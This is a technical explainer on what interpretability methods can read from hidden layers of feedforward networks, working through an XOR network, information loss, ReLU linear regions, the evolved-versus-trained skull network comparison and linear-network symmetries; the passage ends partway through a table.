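# Hidden-Layer Representations in Feedforward Networks and What Interpretability Methods Can Read from Them

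## What a hidden layer computes and what is recorded from it

A feedforward neural network is a function that turns one vector, or list of numbers, into another. For example, it might turn the pixel values of an image into a score for each of ten kinds of object. The network consists of a sequence of layers, each of which multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Every layer but the last then applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result. The network is called "feedforward" because no layer's output returns to an earlier layer. Training adjusts the matrices and constant vectors until the final outputs are close to the desired ones on a set of examples.

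The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. In *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) explain that these layers are called hidden because the training data specify what the last layer should produce for each input, but not what the other layers should produce. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, mainly studies the vectors in these hidden layers. What researchers can find there depends partly on training and partly on the alternation of matrix multiplications and nonlinearities, which is in place before training starts and constrains every network of this kind.

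### The definition

Let x be the input vector and set h_0 = x. Hidden layer number l computes two vectors, one after the other:

z_l = W_l h_(l-1) + b_l

h_l = s(z_l)

After the last hidden layer, the network computes its output y = W_L h_(L-1) + b_L.

The first line is an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. If layer l has n_l coordinates, the weight matrix W_l has n_l rows and n_(l-1) columns, and the bias vector b_l has n_l entries. The second line applies the nonlinearity s to each coordinate separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Older networks often use the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output line has no nonlinearity. Leonardi and Spallanzani (2020) observe in *Analytical aspects of non-differentiable neural networks* that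 this is usual in both applications and theory. A classifier converts the output scores into probabilities in a separate step.

A hidden unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of a hidden layer. Its value in z_l is its pre-activation. The vector h_l, taken after the nonlinearity s is applied, is the layer's hidden representation of the input. Some authors use "activation" for the function s and others for its outputs, and a published plot of "activations" may show values from before or after the nonlinearity. Because s acts on each coordinate separately, it singles out the units as a coordinate system (a privileged basis), which an affine map alone would not do.

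Interpretability methods usually work on many hidden vectors at once. A researcher runs the network on a set of inputs and records one layer's hidden vectors in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, writes this table as an n × h matrix H, for n examples and h hidden units. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues build one such table from 2,000 test images and a layer of 1,000 ReLU units, so it holds two million numbers. They compare rows to see which images the layer treats as similar, and columns to see which units respond to the same images.

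The table records the network's behaviour only on the inputs someone chose, so a unit that stays at zero throughout may be active on other inputs. It also leaves out the weights after the layer, so it does not show how the network then uses the numbers.

Those later weights belong to the decoder, the part of the network that maps h_l to y. The part that maps x to h_l is the encoder. The network can be split this way at any hidden layer, so Armano (2025), in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, applies one analysis to every layer in turn. *Multilayer Perceptrons* splits the network just before the output, treating all the hidden layers together as the representation and what remains as a linear predictor.

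### A network small enough to work by hand

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two binary inputs and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) recounts Minsky and Papert's 1969 proof that a single unit of the kind then in use cannot compute XOR. A network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units can. The weights below come from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. Since there is only one hidden layer, the numbers after h and z indicate the unit.

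h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)

y = h1 - 2h2

In the notation of the definition, all four entries of the first weight matrix are 1, the first bias vector is (0, -1), the output weights are (1, -2) and the output bias is 0. On binary inputs, the first hidden unit counts how many inputs are 1, and the second is positive only when both are. The output equals the count unless both inputs are 1, in which case the second unit subtracts 2 and the output is 0.

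| Input (x1, x2) | Pre-activations (z1, z2) | Hidden vector (h1, h2) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, -1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The third column gives the network's hidden activations for all four inputs. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) share the hidden vector (1, 0). Textbooks present this merger as the trick that makes the problem solvable. The affine map merges the two inputs before the ReLU is applied, because it uses only the sum x1 + x2 and discards the difference, so they already agree in the preceding column.

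The three distinct pre-activation vectors, (0, -1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), lie on one straight line. Along that line, the output has to go from 0 up to 1 and back down to 0, which no affine function can do. The ReLU changes only one number in the table, replacing the -1 in the first row with 0. This moves the first point off the line, so the three points form a triangle, and an affine function can take any values at the corners of a triangle.

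The XOR network also shows that a hidden layer may leave much of its space unused. The hidden layer has two coordinates, but the encoder produces only vectors on a bent line in that plane, which runs from (0, 0) along the horizontal axis to (1, 0) and then diagonally through (2, 1) and beyond. No input, binary or otherwise, gives the hidden vector (0, 1), but the decoder still computes an output for it, since h1 - 2h2 is -2 there. Anyone who writes new values into a hidden layer can easily create such vectors, and the resulting outputs then come from hidden states that never occur when the network runs on an input.

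These weights are one of many solutions. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that training could find equivalent ones, but they would rarely be such simple integers. One alternative comes from doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it. This doubles the first column of the activation table but leaves every output the same, so it is a function-preserving change.

### Without the nonlinearity

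Suppose s does nothing, so that h_l = z_l. Two layers then give

y = W_2 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 W_1) x + (W_2 b_1 + b_2),

which is one affine map with weight matrix W_2 W_1 and bias W_2 b_1 + b_2. The same substitution works for a hundred layers. *Multilayer Perceptrons* uses it to show that hidden layers without a nonlinearity add nothing to what the network can compute. They can even take something away, because a narrow hidden layer limits the rank of the product matrix.

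Without the ReLU, the XOR network collapses to y = (x1 + x2) - 2(x1 + x2 - 1) = 2 - x1 - x2. Its outputs on (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) become 2, 1, 1 and 0. Only the output for (0, 0) is wrong, because that is the only input for which the ReLU changed a pre-activation.

No choice of weights makes the linear version compute XOR. Any affine function f of two variables satisfies f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(0, 1) + f(1, 0), since each side contains every weight once and the bias twice. For XOR, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. Goodfellow and colleagues find that the affine function with the smallest squared error on the four points is the constant 0.5.

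### Information along the chain

Layer l + 1 receives only h_l. If a layer maps two different inputs to the same hidden vector, they also have the same hidden vector at every later layer and the same output. In this sense, successive layers can lose information about the input but never gain any.

The information a layer loses by merging different vectors can be measured as a drop in entropy. The entropy of a random quantity is the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to identify its value. *Flow of Information in Feed-Forward Deep Neural Networks* (2016) proves that entropy never rises from one layer to the next when the layers' vectors take finitely many values. The drop at a layer equals the average entropy within the groups of vectors that the layer maps to the same output.

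If the four XOR inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits. The hidden layer maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same vector. These two inputs occur half the time, and merging them loses one bit when they do, so the hidden vector carries 1.5 bits. The output layer maps the hidden vectors (0, 0) and (2, 1) to the same value, which loses another half bit, so the output carries 1 bit.

The table below lists these numbers for each stage, along with the best possible average score over the four inputs on two prediction tasks. The first task is to predict the input x1 by any method. The second is to predict the XOR value with a linear classifier, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum.

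| Stage | Distinct vectors | Bits about the input | x1, by any method | XOR, by a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 4 | 2 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Pre-activation z | 3 | 1.5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Hidden vector h | 3 | 1.5 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Output y | 2 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The last two columns change in opposite directions. The input already contains everything needed to compute XOR, and a lookup table with four entries would recover it perfectly. The network lets a simpler readout recover XOR, and this improvement happens entirely between z and h, where information is neither gained nor lost.

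Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, built a method on this distinction. They trained a linear classifier on each layer of a network without changing the network. They wrote that "new information is never added as we propagate forward in a model," yet their classifiers did better on deeper layers. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file in raw hexadecimal. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time. In a small network for handwritten digits, they placed classifiers before and after every activation function. Even before training, when the network's weights were still random, the classifiers' error fell from 8% to 2% through the network, and the first ReLU made the largest difference. The choice between recording z and recording h can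 therefore change a result considerably.

Measuring lost information is harder when inputs and hidden units take continuous values. The usual measure is mutual information, the number of bits one variable reveals about another. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) relies on two of its properties: it does not change under invertible transformations, and it cannot increase along a chain of variables (the data processing inequality). Mutual information is hard to apply to an ordinary layer because the layer is deterministic. A sigmoid layer with an invertible weight matrix merges no inputs, and an exact real number can hold unlimited detail. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) notes that the mutual information between input and hidden layer can be finite for ReLU networks but infinite for some continuous inputs when the activation is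 injective, as the sigmoid is. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls the quantity provably vacuous in deterministic networks.

Researchers got finite estimates of the information by sorting hidden values into bins, which led to a long dispute that Armano summarises. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that training first fits the data and then compresses the input. Saxe and colleagues replied that the compression depends on the activation function and may be absent with ReLU, and Amjad and Geiger suspected that it was an artefact of how the information is estimated. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* seems to give the best account of the measurements. It finds that binned estimates track how tightly the hidden vectors of a class cluster together, which is a real property of the layer but concerns distances between vectors rather than information.

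Binned estimates can appear to violate the data processing inequality, although the true values always satisfy it. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review, cites a network in which the estimate for the third hidden layer stayed below the estimate for the fourth throughout training. The third layer had fewer units and therefore fewer bins.

### One affine map at a time

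A ReLU does one of two things to a pre-activation: it passes the number on or outputs zero. Fix which units are active, and every ReLU in the network becomes multiplication by 1 or by 0. Write D_l for the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit of layer l and a 0 for each inactive one. Then h_l = D_l z_l, and with a single hidden layer

y = W_2 D_1 W_1 x + W_2 D_1 b_1 + b_2.

This is the collapsed affine map again, with the rows of the inactive units set to zero. It applies to every input with the same pattern of active units, and such a set of inputs is called a linear region. Deeper networks work the same way, with one matrix D_l for each hidden layer.

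Near the input (1, 1), both units of the XOR network are active and the network computes y = 2 - x1 - x2, so raising either input lowers the output. Near (0.3, 0.3), the inputs sum to about 0.6, so only the first unit is active. The network then computes y = x1 + x2, and raising either input raises the output. Whether the network responds positively to x1 therefore depends on the region the input is in.

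The whole plane divides into three regions, separated by the parallel lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1:

| Region | Active units | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 below 0 | none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 + x2 between 0 and 1 | h1 | (x1 + x2, 0) | x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 above 1 | h1 and h2 | (x1 + x2, x1 + x2 - 1) | 2 - x1 - x2 |

Two units have four possible on-off patterns, but h2 cannot be active while h1 is inactive. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives the general bounds. A ReLU network with N hidden units has at most 2^N linear regions. With two inputs and a single hidden layer of n units, the maximum is 1 + n + n(n-1)/2, which is 4 for n = 2. A network reaches this maximum only if its boundary lines are in general position, which parallel lines are not. Jurafsky and Martin also apply a ReLU to the output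 unit. This doesn't change the output for any of the four binary inputs, but it adds a boundary at x1 + x2 = 2, beyond which their output is zero and the affine version's is negative.

Three of the four binary inputs sit exactly on a boundary. For example, at (0, 1), z2 is 0, and the slope of the output with respect to x1 is 1 on one side and -1 on the other. Software has to return a single number, and *Multilayer Perceptrons* uses the convention that the derivative of ReLU at zero is 0. A program would therefore report a slope of 1 at (0, 1), without indicating that a small increase in x1 changes it to -1. The chapter's justification is that a pre-activation may never be exactly zero in practice. That is reasonable for trained weights with many decimal places, but less so for a hand-built example with integers.

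Depth multiplies the number of regions because later layers act on several regions at once. As x1 + x2 runs from 0 to 2, the XOR output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the network folds one half of that stretch onto the other. Montúfar and colleagues describe hidden layers in general as folding their input space, so that a later layer's computation applies to all the regions the fold has brought together. When a second copy of the same two units receives twice the XOR output, the result rises and falls twice and has six linear pieces (four slopes and a flat stretch at each end). Four ReLU units in a single layer, receiving the same sum, can make at most five. Three copies in a row make ten pieces, compared with at most seven for six units in a single layer, and the gap grows exponentially as more copies are added.

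A hidden unit is also a piecewise linear function of the input. Montúfar and colleagues find the weights that apply to a unit at a given example by tracking which linear pieces are in use in each earlier layer, then display those weights as an image. The weights shown are exact, but they apply only within the linear region containing that example. The zeros in an input's row of the activation table mark the inactive units and so identify its region, except for ties at a boundary. Wide layers produce many zeros. In *Foundations of Computer Vision*, Torralba, Isola and Freeman note that only one part in 2^N of an N-dimensional space has all its coordinates positive, so a ReLU layer maps nearly all of the space onto its boundary axes and planes.

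### Convolutions and skip connections

Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, which fit the same definition. A convolution slides one small set of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. For example, sliding the weights (1, -1) along four pixels gives x1 - x2, x2 - x3 and x3 - x4. This is the same as multiplying by a matrix with three rows and four columns, where each row contains 1, -1 and two zeros. A convolution is therefore an affine map with shared weights, and the results about collapse, lost information and linear regions still apply. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, is a nonlinearity that combines several coordinates, but it too is piecewise linear.

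In practice, a convolutional layer produces a larger table because each filter has a value at every position. Alain and Bengio report that the first layers of the image classifier Inception v3 have a few million values per input, and that a single linear classifier on such a layer can take up several gigabytes. They reduce the number of columns by taking a fixed random subset or by pooling each filter's values over the image. Both methods discard information that the next layer still receives.

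Skip connections change the argument. In a residual network, a block maps its input h to h + r(h), where r stands for a few ordinary layers, so a hidden layer inside r is no longer the only route to the output. If the XOR network is given a skip connection, so that y = x1 + h1 - 2h2, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) still share the hidden vector (1, 0), but their outputs are now 1 and 2. The rule about lost information still holds if the recording also includes every value that bypasses the layer, which here means recording x1 along with h1 and h2. It also holds from one complete block to the next, because a block's output h + r(h) depends only on its input h.

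### What researchers do with hidden vectors

Most interpretability methods do one of five things with hidden vectors. Displaying a unit means using its column of the activation table to show which inputs make its value large, or constructing an input that does. Plotting treats each row as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and draws those points in two or three dimensions. Fitting a probe means training a small model to predict some property of the input from its row while the network stays fixed, ideally with controls for what the probe could learn by itself. A similarity measure takes two tables with the same inputs as rows, from two layers or two networks, and scores how alike they are. Intervening means overwriting part of a hidden vector and running the decoder on the result. For example, with h2 held at zero, the XOR network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2. Only the output for (1,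 1) is wrong, and it comes from the altered vector (2, 0), which no input produces in the unmodified network.

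## Two networks that draw the same skull

For most networks, the activation table covers only the inputs someone chose to run. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) study networks for which it can cover every input. Each network draws one image by taking the position of a pixel and returning the pixel's colour. Visitors to a website bred one that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the error, to train a second network to draw the same skull. The two images look the same, but the networks' hidden layers look very different. They argue from this that good performance does not guarantee well-organised representations, even in large models.

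### A complete picture of a hidden unit

The networks have four inputs: the coordinates x and y, each between -1 and 1, the scaled distance from the centre d = 1.4√(x² + y²), and a constant 1. The three outputs give hue, saturation and brightness. Networks of this type are called compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs.

Only x and y can vary freely, because they determine the other two inputs. An image of 256 × 256 pixels therefore needs an activation table with 65,536 rows, one per pixel. Arranging the values in a unit's column by pixel position gives a picture of the unit's response to every possible input, up to the resolution of the grid.

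A third free input would already require a stack of 256 such pictures for each unit. For a handwritten-digit classifier with 28 × 28 = 784 input pixels, a table with only two possible values per pixel would need 2^784 rows, or about 10^236. No one could arrange those rows in a flat picture so that similar inputs lie side by side.

The image a CPPN draws is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Kumar and colleagues compare it to all the answers a language model could ever give, and warn against reading it as a single generated image.

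### Breeding one network and training the other

The website, Picbreeder, showed visitors 15 images at a time, each drawn by a different network. A visitor selected one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced the next generation by changing weights at random and sometimes adding a unit or a connection. Visitors could publish an image, and others could breed new images from it. Nobody set a target. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything that looked like a skull.

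NEAT starts with very small networks and lets them grow, so the result is a sparse, irregular graph in which some connections skip layers. It also gives each unit its own nonlinearity, such as a sine, a sigmoid or a bell-shaped Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this graph as an ordinary layered network by sorting the units into layers and adding units that copy a value forward, layer by layer, until the last connection that uses it. The rewritten network computes the same function, and the recorded hidden vector at each layer holds everything the later layers need.

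The second network has the same layers and nonlinearities but started from random weights. Kumar and colleagues trained it for 100,000 steps on all the pixels at once, minimising the mean squared error between its image and the evolved one. They also tried training a network with the original irregular wiring, but three runs from different random weights all got stuck on a poor image.

### The pictures, layer by layer

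In the evolved network, symmetric pictures appear in the early layers and persist to the output. Some units show the overall shape of the skull, and others show its eyes, nose or mouth. Only 24 pictures are distinct because the copying units repeat many of them. The trained network's pictures are patchworks of irregular, high-frequency detail. Kumar and colleagues find no symmetric encoding in any of its 12 layers before the output.

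The comparison also included two more Picbreeder images, a butterfly and an apple. The trained butterfly network encodes the left and right wings separately. The evolved apple network has separate units for the stem and the body and combines them later, while the trained one mixes stem, body and background in nearly every unit.

Kumar and colleagues say the trained networks have a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that a network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, with several disconnected mechanisms. "Entangled" means that features that should vary independently affect one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They hypothesize that training a network towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce fractured entangled representations.

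The count of 24 is weaker evidence than the pictures themselves, because a dense network would have many more distinct pictures even if it were well organised. In the evolved network, most of the possible connections are missing, so a copying unit receives one value and passes it on. In the trained network, which is dense, the corresponding unit receives a weighted sum of the whole previous layer and could make an exact copy only if nearly all of those weights were zero.

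### Varying single weights

The pictures don't show what later layers do with each unit. To find out, Kumar and colleagues vary one weight over a range of values, holding the others fixed, and redraw the image each time. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ under intervention, a difference that such tests can expose.

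In the evolved skull network, one weight controls the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem around the top of the apple. Varying a weight in the trained skull network distorts the image and almost always breaks its symmetry. In the trained apple network, a weight that changes the size of the apple also changes the stem.

Kumar and colleagues chose the printed sweeps to show each network in its best light while still representing most of its sweeps, and they published the complete set online. They also state that every weight in the trained skull network gives similarly meaningless changes. They judged by eye which changes were meaningful, and they did not count how many of the evolved network's weights have an identifiable effect.

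The test also favours the evolved network. Picbreeder produced new images by mutating weights, and visitors kept the offspring they liked. A network whose image was ruined by small weight changes would have had few attractive offspring, so visitors were partly selecting for robustness to the kind of change the sweeps make. Gradient descent applied no such selection. Kumar and colleagues reasonably count this robustness among the benefits of open-ended search, but because of this selection, the sweeps are not an independent check on what the pictures seem to show.

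### Why symmetry survives in one network and breaks in the other

Much of the difference comes from how symmetry carries through the layers. A unit's picture is symmetric if h(x, y) = h(-x, y). If every unit in a layer is symmetric, so is every weighted sum of them, and so is any nonlinear function of that sum. All later layers are then symmetric whatever their weights. The evolved network only approximates this case, since its skull is slightly uneven and one eye can close without the other.

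In the trained network, the output is symmetric because asymmetries in the hidden units cancel. Each unit of the last hidden layer is a sum h_i = s_i + a_i, where s_i has the same value at mirrored positions and a_i has opposite values. The output is a sum of terms w_i h_i plus a bias, so it is symmetric only if the terms w_i a_i add up to zero. Adding a small number δ to w_1 adds δa_1 to that sum, which breaks the symmetry unless a_1 is zero everywhere.

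The same thing happens in a tiny, well-organised network. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). A single unit cannot, because its output can only rise or only fall as x increases. Each of the two units is zero on one side of x = 0. If the first output weight changes from 1 to 1.5, the right half of the graph becomes steeper and the left half stays the same. So asymmetric units and a fragile symmetry do not by themselves show that a network has missed a regularity.

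The asymmetry's persistence across layers supports Kumar and colleagues' reading. A second layer could add the two units together and pass on |x|, and everything after it would be symmetric. The trained skull network has 12 layers, and apparently none of them does anything similar.

The starting weights probably matter here. In the evolved network, a connection has a weight of exactly zero until a mutation adds it, so a Gaussian unit can receive only x. With no bias, such a unit is symmetric from the start. The trained network also has Gaussian units, but they start with random weights on all the inputs, which tilt or shift the bell away from the centre line. The training error depends only on the output image, so training does not correct these asymmetries as long as they cancel in that image.

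Because this mixture of nonlinearities is unusual, Kumar and colleagues also trained networks with only ReLU units on all three images. The pictures for the skull still show skull-like shapes covered in erratic fine detail that cancels out by the end, so the mixture does not cause the disorder. However, there is no evolved ReLU network to compare these runs with, and some asymmetry is unavoidable because any first-layer ReLU unit that is active somewhere and has a nonzero weight on x is asymmetric.

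### Whether the coordinates are wrong

The pictures show individual units, but a layer can also be read along other directions, which are weighted combinations of units. The trained network might contain well-organised features that are each spread over many units. A later section proves that a linear network's hidden layer can take almost any shape without changing the output.

No experiment is needed to reject the simplest version of this objection for symmetry. If a layer consisted of symmetric features in rotated coordinates, each unit would be a weighted sum of those features and therefore symmetric too. A layer with asymmetric units can still contain some symmetric directions, along which the a_i cancel. The number of independent symmetric directions does not depend on the coordinates, so it would be a good measure of how much symmetry a layer makes available, but Kumar and colleagues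 do not report it.

They report two other checks. The first uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the hidden vectors vary most, so it can favour some features over others. They drew a picture for each component in every layer of the trained skull network. These pictures look slightly more organised than those of the individual units, but far less organised than those from the evolved network.

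For the second check, they picked a random layer and a random column of its weight matrix, and moved the whole column in a random direction. This is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation or reflection of the coordinates. The evolved network's image again changed in recognisable ways and kept its symmetry, while the trained network's image became distorted. (Their text describes the test image as the skull, and the figure's caption describes it as the butterfly.)

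This result makes it unlikely that the disorder is due only to the choice of coordinates. The layer could still have a few organised directions that random directions miss, because a random direction mixes a little of everything in the layer. The result also covers only rotations and reflections, and a layer's useful features need not be at right angles to one another.

### Wiring and depth

The two skull networks differ in their wiring as well as in how their weights were obtained, since the evolved one is sparse. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's wiring, reset its connection weights to random values and trained it by gradient descent. Many of the hidden pictures came out partly symmetric. The wiring therefore accounts for some of the difference, although the researchers describe the effect as fragile.

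They then looked for good wiring without copying an evolved network. Their method compares the pictures of all the units in a layer, removes one unit from each pair whose pictures are similar enough, retrains the rest, and repeats. On the skull, this cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining pictures were clearly more symmetric. Three standard pruning methods did not produce this structure at comparable sizes, so sparsity alone is not enough to produce it.

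Depth also mattered. The skull network has 12 layers, and the same procedure with 11 or 13 layers gave a patchwork again. A 13-layer network could represent the 12-layer solution by passing its values through one layer unchanged, so the extra layer must affect what training finds. Do and colleagues offer a theory of why good solutions are common only at the right width and depth. Their text predicts that nearly all solutions at that size are compositional, meaning built from reusable parts, but their table puts the share at about 0.3% for a task with three parts.

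To score a network, they add 0.5 to each nonzero weight in turn and show the resulting image to a vision-language model. The score is the fraction of weights that pass. With the best training method, the networks they pruned by similarity score between 0.18 and 0.28 on the three images. Networks pruned by standard methods score 0, and the evolved networks apparently score between 0.57 and 0.86.

These numbers are hard to interpret. According to the main text, a weight passes if the changed image still shows the same object. The criterion in the appendix's prompt is whether the image has changed in a meaningful way, so a weight with no visible effect would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. The effect of a fixed step also depends on how the network scales its weights. For example, doubling the weights into a copying unit and halving those out of it preserves the network's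 function but halves the effect of adding 0.5 to an incoming weight.

### Evolution without people

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of human visitors. Each run had 2,000 sessions of 20 generations, and they repeated each setting six times. The models' archives scored close to the human archive (0.087 against 0.089) on a measure that compares the images with the names of 1,824 common objects. They were less visually varied (0.614 against 0.681), although giving the model up to 1,000 different personalities in its instructions raised this score to 0.665.

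One of the archives contained a rough skull, and Earle and colleagues swept the weights of the network that draws it by up to 1 in each direction. They showed the sweeps that changed the most pixels, a stricter rule than choosing the best-looking ones. The image changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, but no weight opened the mouth or closed an eye.

This suggests that evolution can produce the robustness without human judgement, while the separate control of features may need something that the human visitors supplied. However, the evidence comes from a single network. Earle and colleagues point out that its skull differs from the original and that the comparison is still between evolution and gradient descent on a fixed architecture. Kumar and colleagues cite an older experiment that varied the goal instead. When NEAT had to reproduce a Picbreeder image as an explicit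 target, the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. A fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

### Training for regular pictures

Two of the authors of the original comparison and two colleagues later tried to get better representations out of gradient descent itself. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, add a second network, a "unified factored organizer". It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct it. Here the input comes from the first network's activation table, either one unit's column or one layer's values for a single input. The first network then minimises

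task error + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It can lower the second term by making its hidden values easier to compress. Sheppard and colleagues rescale those values to a fixed mean and variance first, so shrinking them does not help.

Sheppard and colleagues trained networks on the butterfly with this penalty. In the column version, the autoencoder has to compress a unit's picture from 65,536 values to two, with only the unit's layer and type of nonlinearity as extra information. Judging by eye, they found that successful runs gave more regular and more often symmetric pictures than ordinary training. They report that results varied with the random starting weights, and that both networks they show drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. Because the penalty directly rewards simple pictures, getting them is not evidence that the network has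 become better at anything else.

In their second experiment, the organizer did speed up learning. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Such networks often fit the training problems early and solve the rest only much later, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the median run over eight random starts took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the test problems. Adding the organizer cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the organizer cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs with it never reached 99%.

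These largest gains came from applying the penalty to the transformer's attention weights, which control how much each position in the input draws on the others. The penalty on hidden units, which is the closest match to the skull experiment, had a smaller effect. With weight decay, the better of its two versions took 31,000 steps. An autoencoder with fixed random weights, which cannot have learned any regularities, already reduced the number of steps to 41,000. Much of the gain from the hidden-unit penalty may therefore come from forcing the hidden values into a few dimensions, whatever the autoencoder learns.

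### From three images to large models

Kumar and colleagues call their work a position paper and say only that large models could have the same problem. Their evidence from language models is behavioural. In three out of three trials, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as a sign that GPT-3 has separate mechanisms for counting different things. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They say the mechanisms may have merged, or training may have covered more cases.

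The hypothesis is therefore hard to test from a network's outputs alone. An error is evidence of fracture, but a correct answer is not evidence against it, because the trained skull network is also correct everywhere. Testing the hypothesis requires examining hidden layers, where Sheppard and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Other researchers have found orderly geometric structures in language models for counting, colours and days of the week. As evidence for fracture, Sheppard and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that did not affect its meaning.

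Drawing the skull also differs from a language model's task. The skull's training set contains every pixel used to compare the two images, so a network that stores the left and right halves separately loses no accuracy. A language model has to handle text that was not in its training data, where a general rule can make fewer errors than a collection of special cases. The three images show that gradient descent can leave an obvious regularity unused when using it doesn't reduce error, but they give little evidence about what happens when using it does.

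As a more relevant experiment, Kumar and colleagues propose training one network on two, four or eight different skulls, and eventually on vast numbers of them, to see whether it begins to represent their shared symmetry. The closest result so far is from Do and colleagues, who trained a single network on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to select the image. They found no organised structure in its hidden layers, even after pruning by similarity, but those three objects have much less in common than eight skulls would.

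## A linear network whose hidden layer can take almost any shape

The two skull networks are two of many possible ways to draw one image. For a network without nonlinearities, it is possible to write down all the ways of computing one function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, do this for the network

y = W_2 W_1 x,

which has one hidden layer, h = W_1 x, and no bias vectors. The network can only compute what the single matrix W_2 W_1 computes, but it still produces hidden vectors, and its outputs constrain them very little.

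Take any invertible matrix Q with one row and one column per hidden unit. Replace W_1 by QW_1 and W_2 by W_2Q^(-1). Then

(W_2 Q^(-1)) (Q W_1) = W_2 W_1,

so the output stays the same for every input, while each hidden vector h becomes Qh.

For example, let W_1 be the 2-by-2 identity matrix and let W_2 = [1 1]. The hidden vector equals the input, and the output is x1 + x2. Let Q have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new first matrix is Q, and the new second matrix is [1 0].

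| Input | Hidden vector before | Hidden vector after | Output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The inner product of the two hidden vectors (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) rises from 0 to 1, and the angle between them shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees.

Researchers often summarise a layer by these inner products. Let H be the transposed activation table, so that each column is the hidden vector of one input. The representational similarity matrix (RSM) is H^T H, and its (i, j) entry is the inner product of the hidden vectors for inputs i and j. In the example, the RSM changes from [[1, 0], [0, 1]] to [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. If Q is a rotation or a reflection, Q^T Q is the identity, so the RSM stays the same.

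The hidden layer does not determine the function either. Changing W_2 from [1 1] to [1 -1] leaves every hidden vector unchanged, but the network now computes x1 - x2.

### Four families of solutions

Braun and colleagues consider all weights that reach the lowest possible mean squared error on a set of training examples. They assume the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is smaller. An input direction is relevant if the output of the best linear map depends on it, irrelevant if the training inputs vary along it but the output does not depend on it, and unobserved if no training input has a component along it. If the network above trains on (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum x1 + x2 is relevant and the difference x1 - x2 is irrelevant.

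A hidden layer may keep or drop the irrelevant directions. An invertible Q cannot turn one kind of layer into the other, so applying every such Q to a single solution does not produce all the solutions. Braun and colleagues give formulas for the complete set, which they call the general solutions, and for three smaller families within it. In the table, X holds the training inputs as columns, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

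| Family | What it minimises besides the training error | Fixes the RSM? |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | no |
| Least-squares | ‖W_2 W_1‖² | no |
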